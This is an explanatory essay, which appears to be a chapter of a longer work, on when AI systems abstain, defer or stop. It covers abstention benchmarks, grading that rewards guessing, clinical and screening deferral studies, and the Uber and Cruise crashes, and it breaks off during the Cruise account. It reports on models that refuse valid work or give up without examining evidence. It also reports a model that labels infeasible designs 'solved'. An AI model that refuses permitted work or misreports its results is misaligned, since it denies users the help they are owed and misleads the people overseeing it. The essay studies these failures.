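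Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often a model noticed that information was missing and how often it abstained. They then trained two models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it is not.

| Model | Noticed missing information | Abstained | Right on solvable questions |
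|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, after training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, before training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, after training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Before training, the models answered about 60% of the questions whose flaws they had noticed. They also missed the flaw in about half of all the questions, so abstaining every time they noticed one would have raised their abstention rate only to about 50%. After training, the models almost always abstained when they noticed a flaw, and most of their remaining failures came from missing the flaw.

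Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many questions are flawed. Suppose the DeepSeek model receives 1,000 questions. If 100 are flawed, the training prevents about 70 unsupported answers and loses about 45 correct ones. If only 10 are flawed, it prevents about 7 unsupported answers and loses about 50 correct ones. In the second case, the training is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a missing one. A benchmark in which half the questions are flawed can therefore greatly overstate a model's usefulness to people whose questions nearly all have answers.

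### Models from late 2026

Most of those results come from small or older models. The best models of late 2026 do much better on some tests, but they still sometimes recognise a flaw without abstaining.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested 12 recent models on engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. At least one of the requested quantities then had no valid value, and the model was supposed to report that it could not solve the problem. The table shows some of the results.

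| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The top three models rejected nearly every impossible design, even when it exceeded the limit by only 0.01%, and never rejected a valid one. GPT-6 Luna rejected most of the impossible designs but also almost half of the valid ones. Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer for 15 of the 20 impossible beams, running out of time on ten of them.

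Opus 5 failed in much the same way as the older reasoning models. It accepted beams with loads 10% or even 30% above the limit, although it calculated the limits very precisely when Yang and Wang asked for them separately. They then gave it 40 new impossible designs. When they asked for a full solution, Opus 5 accepted 21 of them. In 10 of those 21 replies, it said that the design exceeded the limit but still reported the problem as "solved". When they asked only whether the design was feasible, it rejected all 40 and did not reject any valid designs.

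The model may have avoided reporting a beam problem as unsolvable because doing so meant withholding three valid results. But when Yang and Wang varied the number of valid results, Opus 5 didn't reject fewer designs as that number rose. They suggest that software could ask about feasibility before it accepts a full answer, though nobody has yet tested how much this would help in practice.

Ordinary reading questions show a similar difference between generations. *SAGE-QA* (2026) used 10,000 questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. Frontier models answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open-weight models without extra training. Training the open-weight models further on this task reduced both unsupported answers and needless abstentions, so reducing one doesn't have to increase the other.

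Some recent models have the opposite fault and give up too early. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about how land has changed, which they could investigate with tools and decades of satellite images. Twelve of the questions had too little evidence for an answer, and each model tried each one three times. GPT-6 Astra correctly abstained in all 36 attempts and Opus 5.5 in 35.

But when a question required recognising something in the images, Astra abstained 39% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 4%. Astra usually gave up after about two steps, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. The evidence was available in at least those 12 cases, so Astra was uncertain because it hadn't looked. The two models would have scored almost equally on a test that included only the unanswerable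 questions.

### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if everything in the text is true, the model will make some errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

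Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these facts. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

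Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. If only correct answers count, the second scores 70 and the first scores 60, so a developer who wants to top the rankings has an incentive to choose the second, even though it makes 30 errors and the first makes none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

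p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile only when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, where p is the model's confidence. Chow's rule gives the same threshold when the penalty for abstaining is 1 − t times the penalty for an error.

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
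| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does in use. Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user, so they would accept an arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. Stating the threshold makes the test fair, but it doesn't tell a developer which threshold to use in a product. The right threshold is lower if a user who gets no answer is likely to do something dangerous.

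Yang and Wang tried the penalty of 9 on their engineering problems. Opus 5 went from rejecting 9 of the 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, and the older Opus 4.8 went from 5 to 18, with no false alarms. But Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, began rejecting 16 of the 20 valid beams. The instructions also drew attention to the option of declining, so the scores may not have caused the whole change.

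Training can include the same kind of incentive. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), one sentence in each prompt conveys the reward for abstaining, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above that reward. A developer could then make the model more or less cautious by changing that sentence.

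Gu and colleagues trained a model with a reward that teaches it to abstain when information is missing, but to guess when a question is merely too hard. The model earned a point for abstaining on a flawed question and lost a point for abstaining on a sound one, but lost nothing for a wrong answer to a sound question. If it correctly identified a question as sound but had only a 5% chance of solving it, it would score an average of 0.05 points by guessing and −1 by abstaining.

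### Comparing errors and abstentions together

Comparing models requires both their error rates and their abstention rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a test of factual knowledge that models must answer from memory. Its index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't get right.

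A low hallucination rate can reflect how often a model declines to answer more than how much it knows. In one version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings, a model with only about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

A model can also be highly accurate and still answer when it should abstain. In a later version of the rankings, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right, but Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher index, 54 to Fable's 46. Fable's figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and abstained on only about 10%. So when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer roughly two thirds of the time instead of abstaining.

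Newer versions of a model sometimes abstain less. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that must be answered from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Another way to test a model is to remove the right answer and see whether it abstains more. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on research about the Arctic, and gave eight models the option to abstain. They then replaced each correct option with a wrong one. On average, this raised abstention by only five percentage points. The table shows five of the models, and its last column is an estimate from the published figures.

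| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Accuracy when it answered, correct option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

Wilcox and colleagues count an abstention as false whenever the correct option was present. This is harsh on a model that lacks the knowledge to tell whether the correct option is there. ChatGPT Astra abstained on most of the questions, but about 92% of the answers it gave were correct, so abstaining seems to have removed many likely errors. Sonnet 5 abstained on almost half of the questions, yet its answers were no more accurate than those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rarely abstained. The models differ in knowledge, but Sonnet appears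 to have gained much less than Astra from abstaining.

Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. For every 100 questions with a correct option, Astra gave about 34 right answers and 3 wrong ones, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol gave about 58 right and 42 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, Astra scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 points. A student looking for ideas to check might prefer Sol, while someone writing a safety manual should prefer Astra. These comparisons are rough because language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

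### When agents stop to ask

In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic also classified 500,000 occasions on which its programming agent, Claude Code, stopped and 500,000 on which a person interrupted it. Claude's most common reasons for stopping were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
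- to request missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Only some of these stops happen because the agent is uncertain about what the user wants. An agent without the right password, for example, may be unable to continue, however confident it is. In 32% of the interruptions, the person stepped in to give Claude missing technical context or a correction. A well-timed question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

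Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features affect how often it stops. Claude also did the study's classifying. More importantly, the study didn't compare similar tasks in which Claude did and didn't ask a question, so it can't show whether asking improved the results. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes.

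Like any pause to gather information, a clarifying question is worthwhile only if its expected benefit outweighs the interruption. If misreading a request would waste 40 minutes, and a question that settles what the user meant would take 5 minutes of their time, the agent should ask when its chance of misreading is above 12.5%. The case for asking is much stronger when the agent can't undo its mistake. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API are irreversible, so an agent that asked only before those actions would rarely interrupt anyone.

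### What developers' rules say about refusing

Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats an unhelpful response as a drawback, not a safe default. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, roughly ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking corrects the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because it places not answering above answering wrongly. But it doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, so it can't be used to work out how confident a model must be before answering. The ranking also includes hedged answers, which most benchmarks ignore. A hedged answer gives the user the model's best guess and an indication of how uncertain it is, so the user can decide whether to check it.

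When a request might be harmful, the model is usually uncertain about the user's intent rather than the answer. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may want to avoid an accident or cause one. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it can while keeping the content of its answers safe. For instance, the model could warn the user which products not to mix but leave out details that would mainly help an attacker.

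A partial answer of this kind does reasonably well whatever the user intends, so the model doesn't have to estimate as precisely how likely malice is. OpenAI reports that the method made its models safer and more helpful than training them to refuse did, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. A partial answer works less well when a harmless user needs the same details as an attacker, as security researchers often do.

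Flat refusals remain common in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious programming requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses legitimate ones more often. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic passed some sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that users still got a reply. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one general test of ability, mostly science questions. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

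## What happens to the cases handed to people?

Whether deferral passes the test for total harm depends on how well people handle the cases they receive. Researchers usually estimate this from records of decisions that people and an AI made separately on the same cases. They calculate how often the pair would have been right if the AI had decided some cases and passed on the rest. Like the algorithms that learn when to defer, this calculation assumes that people who know an AI has abstained decide as they would without one.

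### An experiment with clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

The clinicians read descriptions of 45 real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which are treated with antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively. A patient may have any combination of the three, so each patient required three separate decisions. Several physicians had reviewed the patients' records to establish the correct diagnoses.

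Each clinician handled nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI scored how likely each of the three conditions was. 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the scores. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of some scores. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message gave no information about whether the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

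The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which of the 135 predictions to withhold. They describe the mechanism as withholding every wrong prediction and some right ones, with the right ones making up about 11% of the 28 withheld. But the 107 predictions still shown were 91% accurate on average, so a few wrong ones apparently got through.

The table covers only the decisions affected by those 28 predictions.

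| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing the mostly wrong predictions lowered accuracy from 62% to 50%, and withholding them raised it to 55%. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The 5-point recovery is uncertain too, because Jabbour and colleagues tested each AI group against the decisions without AI and not against each other.

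The type of error changed more clearly. When the AI abstained, clinicians gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI. But they missed 42% of the treatments patients needed, significantly more than the 31% they missed without it and about as many as when they saw wrong predictions.

Whether the abstentions reduce total harm depends on the alternative. Suppose 200 decisions are affected, and treatment is right in 100 of them. At the measured rates, withholding the predictions instead of showing them leads to 14 fewer unneeded treatments and one more missed treatment. That reduces harm unless a missed treatment is more than 14 times as bad as an unneeded one. But compared with having no AI, withholding the predictions leads to 11 more missed treatments and one more unneeded one, which is worse however the two errors are weighted. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment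 may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

A hospital deciding whether to use this AI would also have to count the decisions on which the AI gave its opinion. A rise of about two points in accuracy on those 107 decisions would offset the seven-point fall on the 28 where it gave none, and an AI that is right 91% of the time could plausibly produce that rise.

A real system would also be worse at choosing what to withhold, because it wouldn't know the diagnoses. If the AI made the treatment decisions itself and clinicians were right on 55% of the cases it handed to them, deferring would reduce errors only if the AI would have been right on less than 55% of those cases. In the experiment, the AI would have been right on only about 10% of the withheld cases.

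### Why a message might change a decision

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for why clinicians might leave a deferred condition untreated. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or they may have given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see, because those came to mind more easily. An experiment in which the AI withheld all three scores could help separate these explanations, since clinicians would then have no visible scores to focus on.

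Clinicians also found the cases slightly harder when the AI abstained. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated difficulty 1.27 on average, compared with 1.17 without AI and 1.20 when they saw every prediction.

Experience with AI may help clinicians when it abstains. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when it abstained. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its original 61%. This comparison was exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test it for significance because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also more likely to be older, male and physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and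 physician assistants (10 points).

The experiment has other limits. The clinicians answered an online survey and knew that no patient depended on their answers. They had little time to get used to the tool, and training might have reduced the errors. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference between those cases and the later ones, but not differences between the two AI groups, who saw their cases at the same stage.

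### When a deferral message helped

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, all of which an AI had deferred on. For 20 of them, people saw no message. For the rest, they learned that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

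People were right 58.4% of the time without a message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred, a statistically significant gain. Bondi and colleagues think that people may have inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long anyone spent.

Showing the AI's prediction made people less accurate. When they saw a wrong prediction with no warning that the AI had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, because people already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right. This supports withholding uncertain predictions, even though the clinicians reacted badly when told about it.

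Jabbour and colleagues attribute the different results to the task. Each photograph needed one answer, which the AI either gave or withheld, whereas the clinicians saw some of the AI's opinions about a patient and had to supply the rest. The baselines also differ, because Bondi's participants knew throughout that they were working with an AI and saw its messages on most of the photographs. Their experiment therefore measured the effect of a message rather than the effect of introducing an AI that abstains to people who had been working without one. Bondi and colleagues doubted that the result would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise, although two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew that the AI had deferred.

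Deferred cases can be much harder than the rest. Volunteers who had labelled the whole collection of photographs were individually right about 96% of the time, while Bondi's participants were right around 60% of the time on the deferred ones. These were different people, but the difficulty of the photographs must explain most of the drop.

On the test for total harm, 61.9% looks better than the AI's 50%. However, Bondi and colleagues had picked the 80 photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. Without seeing its predictions, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. If the AI would be right on a share a of the photographs it defers, people's accuracy at those rates is

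0.663a + 0.505(1 − a).

Deferral reduces errors only if the AI would have been right on fewer than about 60% of the photographs it passed to people. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would spend at most 3 hours a month on the deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours if they checked every one.

### Deferral calculated from past cases

Simulations give much more favourable results. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2023) presents CoDoC, a system that decides when to use a diagnostic AI and when to defer to clinicians.

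CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, not the image. It uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate whether the AI or the clinicians were more often right at each score. It typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and passes the cases in between to clinicians.

Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to breast scans of 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a further opinion can settle disagreements. CoDoC found as many cancers as the radiologists had, while the number of women called back for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and the average number of human readings per scan fell from 2.1 to 0.7. On these figures, deferral easily passes the test for total harm, because it reduced false alarms and radiologists' work without missing more cancers.

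But the figures assume that radiologists would read a deferred scan as they read any other. CoDoC's developers reused decisions that the radiologists had made years earlier, in ordinary practice. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), two of the developers call the research "purely theoretical" and say that manufacturers and healthcare providers still need to understand how clinicians interact with AI. Radiologists would miss more of the cancers in deferred scans if they reacted to a deferral as Jabbour's clinicians did, but they might find more if they reacted like the people who looked for animals.

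Deferral didn't always help, even in the study's own analysis. Dvijotham and colleagues combined CoDoC with five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of them. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that deferral brought no significant improvement. To check whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the same cases they used to test it, which should have given it an unfair advantage, but it still hardly improved on the AI alone.

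Even where deferral worked, it took up radiologists' time. With one of the three systems, they would have had to read at least 5 X-rays to avoid one unneeded laboratory test, and with another at least 15. Whether deferral reduces harm depends on what else the radiologists could have done with that time.

Simulations can include human reactions if researchers make assumptions about them. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* did this for five ways of using AI with past Australian breast scans. Letting the AI decide only the cases it was confident about improved on current practice. But when the simulated readers leaned towards the AI's opinion, results got worse in arrangements with several readers and better in those with one. To avoid guessing how people will react, *READY or Not* (2026), which is about business software, proposes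 evaluating the AI and the human review as a single system, so that errors made after a handover count against the system.

### Deferral in working screening programmes

Several large studies have since measured what radiologists do when an AI sorts their cases. *Nationwide real world implementation of AI* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of breast screening that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. According to *PRAIM Studie*, the software marked scans as "normal" if it rated them clearly unsuspicious. If a radiologist saw nothing wrong in a scan that the software rated highly suspicious, it displayed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. It did neither for the uncertain scans in between, which is close to abstaining.

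*PRAIM*, an account by Vara, the company that makes the software, reports that radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the AI, without more false positives, and spent 43% less time on scans marked normal. The arrangement as a whole therefore seems to have reduced harm. But the alerts may have produced much of the gain, so these results from real patients can't show how radiologists handled the scans on which the AI gave no opinion. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the scans they read with it may have differed from the rest.

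A trial published in March 2026 went further and let the AI decide that some scans needed no human reader. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial included 31,301 women and reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the scans. The programme detected 15% more cancers but also recalled almost 15% more women. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same, so each extra cancer came with roughly as many false alarms as before. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but a count of cancers alone would leave out the harm of the extra recalls.

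Healthcare Dive reported in 2023 that an AI had cut the work of reading scans by 44% in a randomised trial of 80,000 women, with no loss in cancer detection at an interim check. The AI helped to sort scans for radiologists and did not abstain on the difficult ones.

All three studies measured real behaviour, and their results make it hard to argue that radiologists generally perform worse when they are handed a selected set of cases. But none of the studies compared radiologists who knew that an AI had abstained on a scan with others who read the same scan without any AI. Jabbour and colleagues made that kind of comparison, but without real patients.

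### Rejected images in Thai clinics

Those screening programmes already had radiologists to take the difficult cases. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early, shows what can happen when specialists are harder to reach. Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million patients with diabetes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at 11 clinics there.

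Before the AI arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues report that results for images that looked normal typically took one to two weeks. The AI could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

Google's AI for diabetic retinopathy screening rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took in Thailand, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the rejection rate in the Thai screening work at 8% to 39%.

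Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. The nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected image and thought the patient's trip was unnecessary.

The nurses may sometimes have been wrong, and a high rejection rate does not by itself mean that a system is too cautious. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* describes an American programme in which human readers judged from 3% to 27% of images ungradable. The same paper reports that about half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease, so it would be dangerous to treat a rejected image as a sign of a healthy eye.

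Nobody knows how often the AI would have been wrong on the images it rejected, so we can only illustrate the test for total harm with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients with rejected images have significant disease, and that 30% of both the sick and the healthy patients never make the trip. About 15 people with disease then go unexamined, and 35 healthy people travel unnecessarily. If the AI had instead given an answer for all 100, and every patient it flagged had received care, the referrals would find more disease only if the AI missed more than 15 of the 50.

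When the AI rejected an image, the patient had to travel, whereas under the old procedure a specialist would have read the image remotely, if slowly. The researchers saw the problem and changed the procedure. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside patients' medical records before deciding whether to refer them. This reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, so the AI could keep rejecting the same images with less harm to patients.

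Specialists make mistakes too, even on ordinary images. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites where specialists checked the AI's readings. The AI detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, and the specialists detected 84.8%. The programme referred 31.5% of all patients, but this figure includes referrals for disease and poor eyesight as well as ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many referrals came from rejected images alone. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, raises the question of whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend their referral appointments, which they must do to benefit from the referral.

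Google and Perceptra, which licenses the technology, now plan to use the system more widely, supporting about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years. If the system rejected a fifth of those, specialists would have to review images from about 200,000 patients. Shared among 200 specialists, that would be 100 patients a year each, compared with 500 if they read them all.

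## When is stopping itself dangerous?

A patient whose eye scan is unreadable can usually come back another day. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, so a self-driving system has little time to consult anyone. It also has no neutral option. If it does nothing, the car continues at 45 mph. If it brakes hard, the car behind may hit it, and once it has stopped it is an obstacle. Which of these counts as refusing depends on what the car was already doing. The same dependence on the status quo causes trouble for Bewley's rule.

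### Withholding the brakes in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the speeds and distances in the report. Ordinary braking is about 2 or 3 m/s².

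| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action | Braking needed to stop in time (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | 2 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path | 2 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path | 2.5 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | 3 to 4 |
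| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path | 4 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path, so the car plans to steer around it | 7 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path and too late to steer around | 8 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Over 40 |

Every time the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted that she would stay where she was or, when it took her for a vehicle or a bicycle, that she would travel along her lane.

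At 1.2 seconds the system recognised an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that called for very hard or very sudden braking. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

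After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The delay was harmful, but removing it would not have been enough. The system's limits allowed braking of up to 7 m/s² and required it to build up gradually. If the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have been going at about 35 mph when it reached her. If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. (Both figures are rough and ignore any lag in the brakes.)

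The car lost more time in the four seconds before the emergency. Its sensors had detected an object, but the system kept changing its classification of the object and its prediction of the object's path. It treated each new guess as reliable and kept its speed. Slowing down would have been a sensible response to this uncertainty and would have required only moderate braking, though the car would also have slowed needlessly for some plastic bags and parked bicycles.

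The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, which they traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

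Most of these causes concern the fallback. Holding back from braking was defensible only if someone else was ready to brake, and Uber had made that less likely. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to brake as hard as the system's limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision. It also put a second operator back in the car.

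### The minimal risk condition

A car without a human operator needs its own fallback. SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, calls the end point of that fallback a minimal risk condition. A level 3 car can rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, but a level 4 car must be able to reach this condition by itself.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite its name, it need not be the option with the least risk, and the standard does not claim to cover safety. A car parked at the kerb can meet the definition, and so might one stopped in a traffic lane.

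Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum that any stop must meet. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a car that pauses in moving traffic to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He adds that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would at least be more accurate.

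Companies plan these fallbacks in advance. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked faults in its cars by how well the car could still drive. A car with a minor fault could finish its shift. One with a more serious fault would pull over, and one that lost its main driving system entirely would stop in its lane. This is a reasonable way to deal with a broken sensor, because a car that can do less should attempt less. It works less well when nothing in the car is broken but it has misinterpreted its surroundings.

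### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, but it hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

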